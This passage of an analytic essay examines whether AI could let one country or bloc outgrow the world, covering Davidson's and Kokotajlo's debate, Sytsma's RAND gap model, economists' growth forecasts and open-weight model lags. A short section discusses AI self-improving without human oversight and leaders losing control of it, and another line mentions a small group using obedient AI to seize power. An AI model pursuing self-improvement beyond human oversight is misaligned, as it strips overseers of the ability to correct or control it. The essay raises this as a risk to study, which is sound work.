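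This reply assumes that everyone loses equally. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output, and its production falls to a third of its previous level while everyone else's falls only to a half. The two sides would then produce the same amount, and the leader would lose its majority. A country that had specialised in AI might well depend on foreigners more than they depended on it. Davidson has also suggested that ASML could demand a large share of the profits from new chip machines, because it could wait a few months and deal with the second-placed AI company instead.

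### Copying

Davidson finds it a fairly convincing objection that the leader has to discover new technology, while followers can copy it. This is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing time. Davidson thinks the graph alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any AI sold to the public, or buy a robot or a phone and take it apart.

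When an American company sells a new technology to a German one, both profit. But Germans also learn something about how the technology works, and the seller doesn't bear the resulting loss to America. Thousands of such sales would raise American output but lower America's share of world output. To prevent this, the government would have to ban its companies from deals that make its own citizens richer, and Chinese companies might pick up the customers.

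Geography makes the problem worse, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. An AI that can design better machines is worth most to whoever can build them. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place abroad, as in his example of the German factories, and the first robots would then build the next ones in the same places. He leaves open whether American companies would still own the factories or charge enough for their AI to capture most of the profits.

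He sees two ways a country might make the effort anyway. A small group that had seized power could use obedient AI systems to block any trade that helped foreigners catch up. Or the United States and its allies could extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. The second seems more likely, since many Americans would object to excluding other democracies and making everyone poorer.

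### A dangerous precedent

If 100 people each controlled an equal share of the economy and any majority could outgrow the rest, 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson gives four reasons why the process might start anyway. The members might take the risk, as people do when they join a coup. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, and not expect any smaller group to find an equally strong reason to break away. AI might help them make promises they could not later break. Or the winner might be a single country, whose government could stop part of its economy from splitting off. He finds the arguments about ideology and government power the most convincing.

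Government power is a good answer for a single country, but the allies in a bloc would be right to worry. The United States produces almost exactly half of the output of the bloc described above, so with one partner it could later outgrow its remaining allies, just as the bloc had outgrown everyone else. A shared belief in democracy might prevent that, but the allies would have to rely on it for as long as the arrangement lasted. They would have good reason to ask for binding guarantees before joining.

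Davidson's argument holds up against these objections only if the country or bloc has more than half of world output, accepts slower growth for a time, acts as one and keeps its technology from spreading. A country that merely tried to get as rich as possible would sell its technology to everyone, so it would not meet the last condition. Davidson therefore concludes that only a coordinated effort could succeed.

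### Would a lead of a few months be enough?

Kokotajlo, replying to Davidson's essay, argued that copying would matter much less than Davidson feared. People leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, its rivals would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would replace the employees who now know the secrets. At 100 times the normal pace, six months would bring 50 years of normal progress. Kokotajlo thinks that with a six-month lead, even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

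Davidson answered that the followers would have AI as well. If AI can design a product 100 times faster, it should also be able to copy one 100 times faster, especially with a sample to study. How fast the followers could copy would therefore depend on how good their AI was. In Kokotajlo's scenario AI 2027, when the leader is working at 100 times normal speed, a project six months behind still has AI that falls short of the best human researchers. Davidson conceded that copying could well be too slow then. But he expects the burst of software progress to end eventually, after which the followers would get equally good AI. They would have time to catch up if industry still had years of growth ahead.

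The dispute is largely about how fast factories and robots could multiply during the lead. To match the rest of the world combined in six months, the United States would have to double its output in less than four months, even if no other country grew. A country with 1 percent of world output would have to double its output every four weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a doubling time of 1.2 years with present production methods. At that rate, the United States would go from 25 percent of world output to only about 31 percent in six months, and that leaves out the years it would need to rebuild its economy around heavy industry.

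Kokotajlo's conclusion therefore requires radically better technology as well as better AI. He thinks this is plausible, and puts the chance that a large population of superintelligent systems could develop something like self-replicating nanotechnology within three months between 5 and 50 percent. Davidson agreed that it was above 5 percent. Kokotajlo also expects a leader to use its head start to slow its rivals through sabotage or political manoeuvring. Davidson thought this might be the strongest argument, because a leader that could keep others from building superintelligence for years would no longer need to hurry. But a country that sabotages its rivals is no longer winning through growth alone, and it gives them a reason to retaliate.

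### Making a lead permanent

A country that reached 90 percent of world output would eventually run out of technology to discover, and the others would catch up. Davidson argues that it could still stay ahead by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the country used its temporary lead to take control of the rest, it would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology, because the others would have far less energy.

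It is less clear whether space could also make a country dominant in the first place. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only 60 percent of the new resources, leaving its share unchanged. Its rivals would have good reason to resist if it tried to take more. It might get more if the first country to arrive could keep the others out, or if it could convince its rivals that their sovereignty on Earth was safe. In the toy example, claiming resources in proportion to output would not speed up A's growth, but it could stop A's advantage from fading.

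Wealth on Earth might become harder to lose as well. *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) begins with a simple model in which whoever controls 1 percent of the world's resources and invests all of it still controls 1 percent later. Owners who consume part of their income gradually lose share to those who do not. The richest families of the year 1000 do not have a large influence on the world today, as they would if this model described history accurately.

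Christiano suggests four reasons. Parents cannot determine what their children will value. Someone who owns 1 percent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 percent of the world's income, because most income goes to wages. Governments tax and redistribute wealth. Owners also die and leave their money to heirs and managers with other aims.

He argues that AI could reverse all four. Owners could choose the values of the machines that succeeded them. If machines did all the work, someone who owned 1 percent of them would also receive 1 percent of the income from labour. The machines might win political rights and vote against redistribution. A trusted AI manager could run an estate indefinitely, or make copies of itself. The distribution of wealth soon after human-level AI might then last a very long time. Christiano called this "plausible though very far from certain".

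His argument is about people and their values, so it does not apply neatly to countries. It also explains why shares might stay the same, but not how one country's share becomes large in the first place. A follower that owned 10 percent of the world's machines and reinvested at the same rate as the leader would also keep its 10 percent. The argument about taxes is the least convincing, because a government with enough power can tax or seize foreign-owned factories on its territory, whatever goals the machines inside them have.

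### Why most economists do not expect an explosion

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters how AI would affect the US economy. The median forecast in every group was growth of about 2.5 percent a year. The economists gave a 14 percent chance that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Asked to assume that it would, they gave a median growth forecast of only 3.5 percent for 2050. They were much less sure of this figure, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey.

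The experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Economists who expected modest growth pointed out that power plants and data centres take years to build and that earlier technologies, such as electricity, took decades to raise productivity. A minority of researchers expect much faster growth. Karger and colleagues cite a review in which Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly even if AI can broadly replace human labour.

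The survey ended in February 2026, and some respondents might now expect faster progress in AI, but that need not change their view of economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, yet consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, and even that would double incomes in about 15 years. They have also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

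They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, but say that five things would all have to happen:

- Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy.
- People would have to keep spending heavily on what machines can make, instead of on human services or scarce goods such as land.
- Someone would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest to produce it.
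- AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave the economy largely undamaged.
- AI would have to automate research and so speed up technology itself.

A country determined to outgrow its rivals might get around some of these obstacles. If its government directed most of the country's output into chips, factories and power plants, the government would be the buyer, and consumers' tastes would matter less. The country would still need automation to work at every step of building them.

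Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain why a few remaining steps could matter so much. In their model, tasks are weak links, meaning each is essential and unlimited amounts of one cannot replace another. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, and one can be substituted for another only half as easily as in a standard model. If machines did nine of them in unlimited quantities, output would rise tenfold and then stop rising, unless more people moved to the tenth. Jones makes the same point about computers in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

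In preliminary results, Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that forecasts of slow growth are really predictions that full automation will not happen. This is mostly true of Jones and Tonetti's forecast, since growth in their model explodes once automation is complete. It is also consistent with the survey, which asked economists to assume very capable AI but let them expect businesses to adopt it slowly.

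However, one country could outgrow the others without explosive growth if it grew faster than they did for long enough. If weak links limited AI to a single tenfold rise in output, and only the United States got it, the American share of world output would rise from 25 to 77 percent. At more ordinary growth rates the process would be slow, and rivals would have time to copy what worked. With growth of 5 percent in the United States and 2 percent elsewhere, the United States would need about 38 years to pass half of world output. With 3.5 percent against 2.5, it would need more than a century.

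The reinvestment could also stop. Most of the money going into AI comes from private companies, which need investors to keep believing in the technology. In a survey described in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), macroeconomists expected growth to continue but named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession.

History offers some support to both sides. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu argues that growth has sped up before, first with farming and again with industry, and that many countries have grown at double-digit rates. But those countries were catching up with richer ones, so they aren't examples of a leading country growing that fast.

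## When does an early lead widen, and when does it close?

Davidson's argument depends on the leader working hard to keep its technology at home. In his RAND study, Sytsma asks which forces would widen or close a lead without that effort, and how strong each would have to be. He models two blocs that begin equal, except that one has a short head start.

A lead counts as a decisive economic advantage if it keeps widening by itself and the follower cannot restore the balance, so whether the gap is growing or shrinking matters more than its size. A country ten times as rich as its rival does not have this advantage if the gap is shrinking by itself, but a country only 5 percent richer might if its lead is growing.

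### Three gaps

The model tracks how far ahead the leading country is in technology, deployment and hardware. Technology is how productive each unit of work is, whether a person or an AI does it. Deployment is how much work AI does across the economy. Hardware is the chips, data centres and power that AI runs on. Together, these three gaps determine a fourth, the gap in income per person.

Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs. A gap of 0 means they are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Doubling a gap therefore squares the ratio, so a leader that is twice as rich becomes four times as rich after one doubling and 16 times as rich after two.

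Writing x for the technology gap, z for deployment, h for hardware and y for income, the three equations are:

Yearly change in x = φ + λx·x + β·(the smaller of z and h)

Yearly change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h, when z is larger than h)

Yearly change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The head start: what the leader gains each year in technology, deployment and hardware while it lasts | 0 to 1 each |
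| λx | Whether a technology gap fades (below 0) or feeds itself (above 0) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology improves because it uses more AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the lead in deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
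| μ | How much a lead in income adds to the lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A λx of −0.14 halves the technology gap about every five years if nothing else affects it. At 0.5, which would represent an intelligence explosion, the gap doubles every 1.4 years. The technology equation uses the smaller of z and h because companies learn only from the AI they run, and their hardware limits how much they can run.

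Income depends on these gaps and on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, which earns 30 percent of income in the model. If investment responds quickly, the leader's capital soon grows to match its productivity, and the income gap is x + z, or x + h if hardware is the limit. If investment responds slowly, a bloc that doubles its productivity is at first only about 62 percent richer, and the rest of the gain arrives over many years.

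### When hardware is plentiful

Suppose the head start is over, hardware is not a constraint, and λx and λz are both negative, so the leads in technology and deployment would each fade on their own. The leads can still widen if they reinforce each other strongly enough.

Copying removes |λx| × x from the technology gap each year, while learning from use adds β × z. These balance when x is β/|λx| times as large as z, so a deployment gap of 1 can sustain a technology gap of β/|λx|. By the same reasoning, a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|. Multiplying the two gives the effect of one trip round the loop. If the product is more than 1, each gap sustains a larger version of itself and both widen. That happens when

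β × ρ > λx × λz

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of the fading. The two minus signs on the right cancel.

Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel, and his example shows how it can overcome strong fading. Each of the three leads fades at a rate of 0.2 a year, which on its own would halve it in three and a half years, but β and ρ are both 0.9. Their product is 0.81, which exceeds 0.04, the product of the fading rates for technology and deployment. With plentiful hardware, the technology and deployment gaps would double every year, even though a technology lead does not reinforce itself and an AI is only as productive as a person.

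### When hardware is scarce

A leader whose technology improves quickly will soon want to use more AI than its chips can run. The hardware gap then replaces the deployment gap in the loop. Better AI still makes more companies want to use it, but there are no spare chips to run it on, so ρ drops out of the condition. The lead can widen only if the leader uses the extra income from its technology to buy more hardware.

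A hardware gap of 1 can still sustain a technology gap of β/|λx|, since running more AI teaches the leader more. In the other direction, a technology gap of 1 raises income enough to add μ to the hardware gap each year. The extra hardware also earns income, which pays for part of its own upkeep, so the hardware gap fades at a rate of |λh| − μ instead of |λh|. The lead widens when

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

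This inequality restates the reinvestment argument from the earlier sections. If μ is zero, the left side is zero and the right side is above zero, so the lead always closes. Raising μ both strengthens the loop and weakens the fading. The same inequality appears in the version with slow investment, so slow investment delays the result without changing the threshold.

The next table applies both conditions to three of Sytsma's examples. A lead widens if the first number is larger than the second.

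| Example | If hardware is plentiful | If hardware is scarce | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | Closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | Closes very slowly |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | Widens |

The flywheel passes both tests, but scarce hardware lengthens the time the gaps take to double from one year to about four and a half. Reinvestment now drives the growth.

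In the "stable gap" example, the lead closes only because hardware is scarce. It halves about every 32 years, so slowly that it looks permanent on Sytsma's 20-year chart. The example sets μ at 0.05, close to the threshold of about 0.064 above which the lead would widen. Sytsma chose his range for μ to represent extra spending on AI infrastructure of between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP a year. The low end resembles recent worldwide spending on cloud computing, and the high end resembles a wartime mobilisation. If μ is read as this share of GDP, the leader in this example would have to raise its spending from about 5 percent to just over 6.4 percent for its lead to widen.

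### The simulations

Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each value uniformly at random from a range. He tested head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and slow investment, and simulated 20 years in each run. The extra gains from φ, ξ and ψ faded after the head start ended.

He singled out the runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich per person as the follower. If both start equally rich, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to reach that ratio. If their populations were also equal, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would then spend ten times the follower's entire income.

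| Head start | Lead closes (fast / slow investment) | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% | 58% |

The lead was on course to close in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start lasted. A longer head start mainly made the gap larger by year 20 in the runs where it was widening.

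In the remaining runs, about 28 percent of the total, the lead was widening but had not reached a hundredfold. On average, the leader was only 30 percent richer after 20 years. Sytsma counts these as cases of decisive economic advantage because the gap itself causes further widening. That fits a definition based on whether the gap is growing, but it is hard to believe that a follower with three quarters of the leader's income could do nothing about it. His mathematical test shows whether a gap would widen if nobody changed course, not whether the follower still has useful responses. He examines that separately by simulating late intervention.

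Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had an intelligence explosion, meaning that λx was above zero. Hardware reinvestment drove the gap in another 80 (4 percent), and the flywheel alone drove it in two. Most flywheels ran short of hardware as deployment grew and depended on reinvestment from then on.

In a shorter summary of the study, Sytsma gives a median time to reach a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

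### Why half the runs does not mean a 50 percent chance

About half of the 4,000 runs ended in a hundredfold gap. Treating that share as a probability requires assuming that every value in Sytsma's ranges is equally likely in the real world, which he does not claim.

The range for λx matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so λx is positive in 62.5 percent of the draws, meaning that a technology lead reinforces itself. All of these draws automatically count as widening, because λx × λz is then negative and β × ρ is never negative. About 78 percent of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others.

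A reader can therefore substitute a different guess for the chance that λx is above zero. If it were 10 percent instead of 62.5, and everything else stayed the same, about 13 percent of runs would reach a hundredfold gap. At 50 percent, about 42 percent would. Sytsma's robustness checks varied assumptions that matter much less. Lowering the bar to a fiftyfold gap added about one percentage point, and reducing capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changed the share of runs with a decisive advantage by less than one point.

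The upper limit of 0.50 is also uncertain. Sytsma based it on *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which examines what would happen if AI took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. If so, better AI could speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slowed it down. A fixed supply of chips would limit how many experiments could run at once, and training each new model could take months, but they thought researchers could plausibly overcome both problems.

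To turn this into a value for λx, Sytsma started with a six-month doubling time for software progress and assumed that automated research would make it four times as fast. He also assumed that half of this progress would matter to the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would survive copying. The result was about 0.5. If only a tenth of the extra speed survived, λx would be about 0.2.

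The calculation also seems to mix two quantities. It estimates how much the technology gap would grow each year, but λx is multiplied by the existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. A constant yearly addition to the gap would belong with φ, the head-start term. If copying also removed a fixed share of the gap each year, the lead would eventually level off.

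Sytsma acknowledges that no data support the ranges for β and ρ, and these ranges make the flywheel condition easy to meet. With every value in the middle of its range and λx at −0.15, the loop is about 0.25 when hardware is plentiful, against a threshold of 0.034. Even with the fastest fading he allows, about two thirds of the draws would meet the condition. When hardware is scarce, the middle values give a loop of 0.026, just below the threshold of 0.028. So in the runs without an intelligence explosion, hardware limits are the main reason the gap closes.

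Those limits are a weak part of the model. Sytsma treats hardware as scarce whenever the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. This compares the two blocs with each other but ignores how many chips each one needs. Even if both had more chips than they could use, the model would still limit a leader that was further ahead in deployment than in hardware. If chips became abundant, many of the leads that close in the simulations might widen instead.

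### What a linear model leaves out

In Sytsma's equations, every feedback is proportional to the size of the gap. Doubling all the initial gaps therefore doubles every later gap, but does not affect whether the lead eventually widens or closes. The finding that longer head starts affect severity but not direction follows from the form of the equations. In reality, a small lead might close while a large one widened, for example if a country needed a minimum number of chips to train a competitive model.

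Proportional feedback also becomes implausible when the gap is large. In the flywheel example with scarce hardware, the logarithm of the income ratio grows by about 15 percent a year. Once the leader is 100 times as rich as the follower, the ratio doubles every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers a doubling every 1.2 years the fastest growth possible with present production methods. If the follower's economy were not growing, the leader would pass that rate when it was about 40 times as rich. The model leaves out the mines, building sites and physical limits that would slow growth.

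Software may have limits too. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates how far AI software could improve before reaching them, while Sytsma's model sets no limit. Once the leader hit such a limit, the follower could catch up in software, as Davidson told Kokotajlo. By then, though, the leader might have built a large lead in hardware.

Sytsma suggests making the model more realistic by letting the follower catch up faster as the gap grows, because it has more to copy. A lead that now widens forever would then settle at some very large but finite size. That limit would matter little to the follower if the final ratio were 50 to 1, but a great deal if it were 3 to 1. The linear model can identify which small leads start to widen, but it is much less useful for predicting how large they become.

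### If people are still needed

Sytsma also relaxes his assumption that AI can do every human task. While people still do much of the work, a lead in AI deployment adds less to output, so the leader reinvests less income in hardware. This feedback between output and hardware approaches its full strength as AI takes over. A continuing need for people would therefore tend to delay a decisive advantage, but not rule it out.

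However, his alternative still assumes that enough AI can eventually replace people. It does not cover the economy that Jones and Tonetti describe, in which a few essential human tasks limit what everything else can produce. There, a leader with ten times as much AI as its rival might be only slightly richer, because the same human tasks would limit both countries.

Sytsma's equations also assume that better technology raises the output of human and AI workers equally. If better AI left the remaining human tasks as slow as before, a technology lead would raise income much less, and the leader would have little extra to reinvest. In the "stable gap" example, a modest rise in reinvestment is enough to reach the threshold, but the threshold would be much further away if most of the leader's technological gains never became income.

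### When each country leads in something different

The leader in the simulations starts ahead in technology, deployment and hardware at once. Real countries may each lead in different areas, as Bauschard suggested when he asked what a country would be leading in.

In the flywheel example, suppose both countries run as much AI as their hardware allows, but one has 20 percent better technology and the other has 10 percent more hardware. By Sytsma's equations, the country with better technology would lose that lead in a little over two years, and its rival would then pull further ahead. A hardware lead counts about three and a half times as much as an equal technology lead here, because hardware produces the learning that improves technology. With weaker learning, better technology would count for more.

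Sytsma draws a similar conclusion about China, whose ability to build infrastructure and deploy AI widely might give it an advantage without the best models. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) uses a different kind of simulation, in which the United States keeps a stable lead in output while AI mainly assists people. When AI becomes an independent producer, growth depends more on how many AI agents a country has and how capable they are, and China gains ground because both are rising quickly there. That result depends on those trends continuing, just as Sytsma's depends on his ranges. But the two models differ on who benefits once AI works on its own, so neither reliably predicts who would win.

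The model also leaves out the possibility that the leader chooses to save more than its rival. Sytsma uses μ to describe how a richer bloc can afford more hardware, and his equations for slow investment give both blocs the same savings rate. The country in the previous section's toy example won by reinvesting a larger share of its income. In Sytsma's terms, that would permanently add to the hardware gap, but his head-start term ψ fades within two years.

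A permanent boost to the growth of a country's hardware lead can make a large difference even when leads tend to close. In the "stable gap" example, suppose both countries start level and run all the AI they can, but the leader's higher savings add 5 percentage points a year to the growth of its hardware lead. After 20 years, the leader would be about three times as rich as its rival, and the gap would continue to widen for decades before levelling off. Sytsma's simulations may therefore understate what a country determined to reinvest could achieve, at least until its rival also saved more.

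### If the leader cannot rely on its AI

Most of Sytsma's hundredfold gaps come from runs in which AI speeds up its own improvement, where his assumption that a country can control its AI is hardest to defend. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that because alignment is uncertain, developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Following this advice would slow the leader somewhat and lower λx. The leader might move faster by ignoring it, but might also lose control of its AI and so win nothing.

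Smaller failures could also affect a lead. In another RAND study, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) treats AI accidents as a normal consequence of using the technology and explores how different levels of losses would change a country's gains. He argues that even a modest advantage in coping with accidents could compound into a decisive one. In Sytsma's equations, the country that deploys AI fastest has the advantage, but if rapid deployment caused more accidents, a slower, more careful follower might lose less and catch up.

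### Does a technology lead feed itself?

Because λx matters so much, evidence about its sign is more useful than further simulations. Some became available in November 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's researchers estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI.

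The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

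Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that λx is above zero, because it concerns one company's pace and λx describes the gap between two blocs. Both blocs could accelerate while the gap closed if the follower's AI sped up its research almost as much, or if the follower could quickly copy the leader's discoveries. λx is positive only if the extra speed the leader gets from having better AI exceeds everything the follower regains by copying.

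Part of the acceleration may also come from hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test their ideas. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In his formula, doubling the computing power for research, with the same amount of research labour, makes software progress about 37 percent faster.

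Sytsma's model leaves out this direct effect and lets hardware improve technology only by allowing more AI to run in the economy, which provides experience to learn from. If chips also speed up research directly, their effect should be added to β in the condition for scarce hardware. In the "stable gap" example, β is 0.2, and adding only 0.1 would bring the lead exactly to the threshold. Tadepalli's argument therefore weakens the case that technology leads reinforce themselves but strengthens the case that reinvesting in hardware widens a lead. Hardware reinvestment produced only 4 percent of the hundredfold gaps.

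The lower end of the range for λx may be too cautious in the other direction. Sytsma based it on estimates that knowledge gained from research loses about 15 percent of its value a year, and allowed for up to twice that rate. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower instead closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month through AI diffusion, while also doing its own research. Sytsma's fastest rate of fading equals closing about 2.5 percent of the gap a month.

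If a lead in AI halved every year, λx would be about −0.69, far outside his range. With hardware scarce and his other parameters in the middle of their ranges, the loop would be 0.026, below the 0.127 needed for the lead to widen, so the lead would close. The lead in the flywheel example would still widen, with a loop of 0.09 against a threshold of 0.069, but only because the example assumes that a country learns an enormous amount from using AI.

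## How fast do AI capabilities spread from the leader to other countries?

In early December 2026, the best open-weight AI model was Chinese, and it was about three months behind the best American model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with enough chips can run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. The first publicly available proprietary model to score as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

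The lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day every day. The lag measures how long ago the leader was at Kimi's level, not how long Moonshot will need to reach the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to Kimi's 337.

Most other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar index for hacking skills alone. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

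| Test | Models compared with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | Best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Epoch's index, since January 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Epoch's index, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch's cyber index | Best open-weight model | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks | Open-weight models | 4 to 6 months |
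| Private benchmarks | Open-weight models | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that developers train for the public tests, which would make popular indexes understate the true lag. Experience at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, fits this. Its article *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on the firm's own benchmarks, yet the firm still prefers Fable for daily work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also reports that Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 points on a test of professional work that uses chess-style ratings, which means Fable wins about 63 percent of direct comparisons.

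### Is the gap growing or shrinking?

The gap in months shrank between late 2024 and mid-2026. Using another Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that open-weight models went from almost 10 months behind to between 2 and 3.5 months behind. The gap did not shrink steadily. The widest gap came with the V3 model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, in December 2024, and less than a month later the company released R1, which was only 130 days behind by Raschka's method.

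Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to catch up with the first leading model of each new generation. DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Moonshot needed 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents. They find that the time halves with each generation. However, the leaders had advanced further by the time the followers caught up with these models.

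Mozilla's analysis uses METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones. But the length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and at those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months. Small changes in either rate would change that estimate a lot.

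However, some recent evidence suggests the gap may be widening. Epoch's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026 (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 percent in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). These figures are hard to interpret unless we know how hard the last few points are to gain. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 8 percent below Fable 5.2, a gap equal to three months of progress.

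The gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant, just as the distance grows between Kokotajlo's two accelerating cars. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the error OpenAI's models make when predicting text has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. By this measure, a three-month lag now equals about 21 months at the old pace. However, OpenAI ran the test on its own code, and better prediction does not translate directly into more useful work.

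### Models that nobody outside can use

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's latest charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2.

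Adding those delays to Kimi's 93 days would put Moonshot about 7 to 10 months behind the best American model in existence. The actual gap would be smaller if Chinese companies also hold back their best work, which outsiders cannot easily check.

The hidden gap could be decisive if the route to dominance is an intelligence explosion, because an unreleased model can speed up its owner's research. An unreleased model does much less for the wider economy, because other businesses cannot use it. A leader that kept its best models secret would make them harder to copy, but it would give up sales that could pay for more chips.

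### The channels

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capability into two parts. One is homegrown and comes from Chinese chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, copying, espionage and returning staff. The measured lag combines the two, so it cannot show how far China would fall behind if the United States closed every channel. It also cannot show how quickly China would advance if American companies slowed down.

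Published methods are the oldest way that AI capabilities spread between countries. Leading American companies now reveal much less about how they build their models, but rivals can still learn what is possible from a new product, as they did from o1. American companies can also learn from Chinese ones, since DeepSeek described in a paper how it trained R1.

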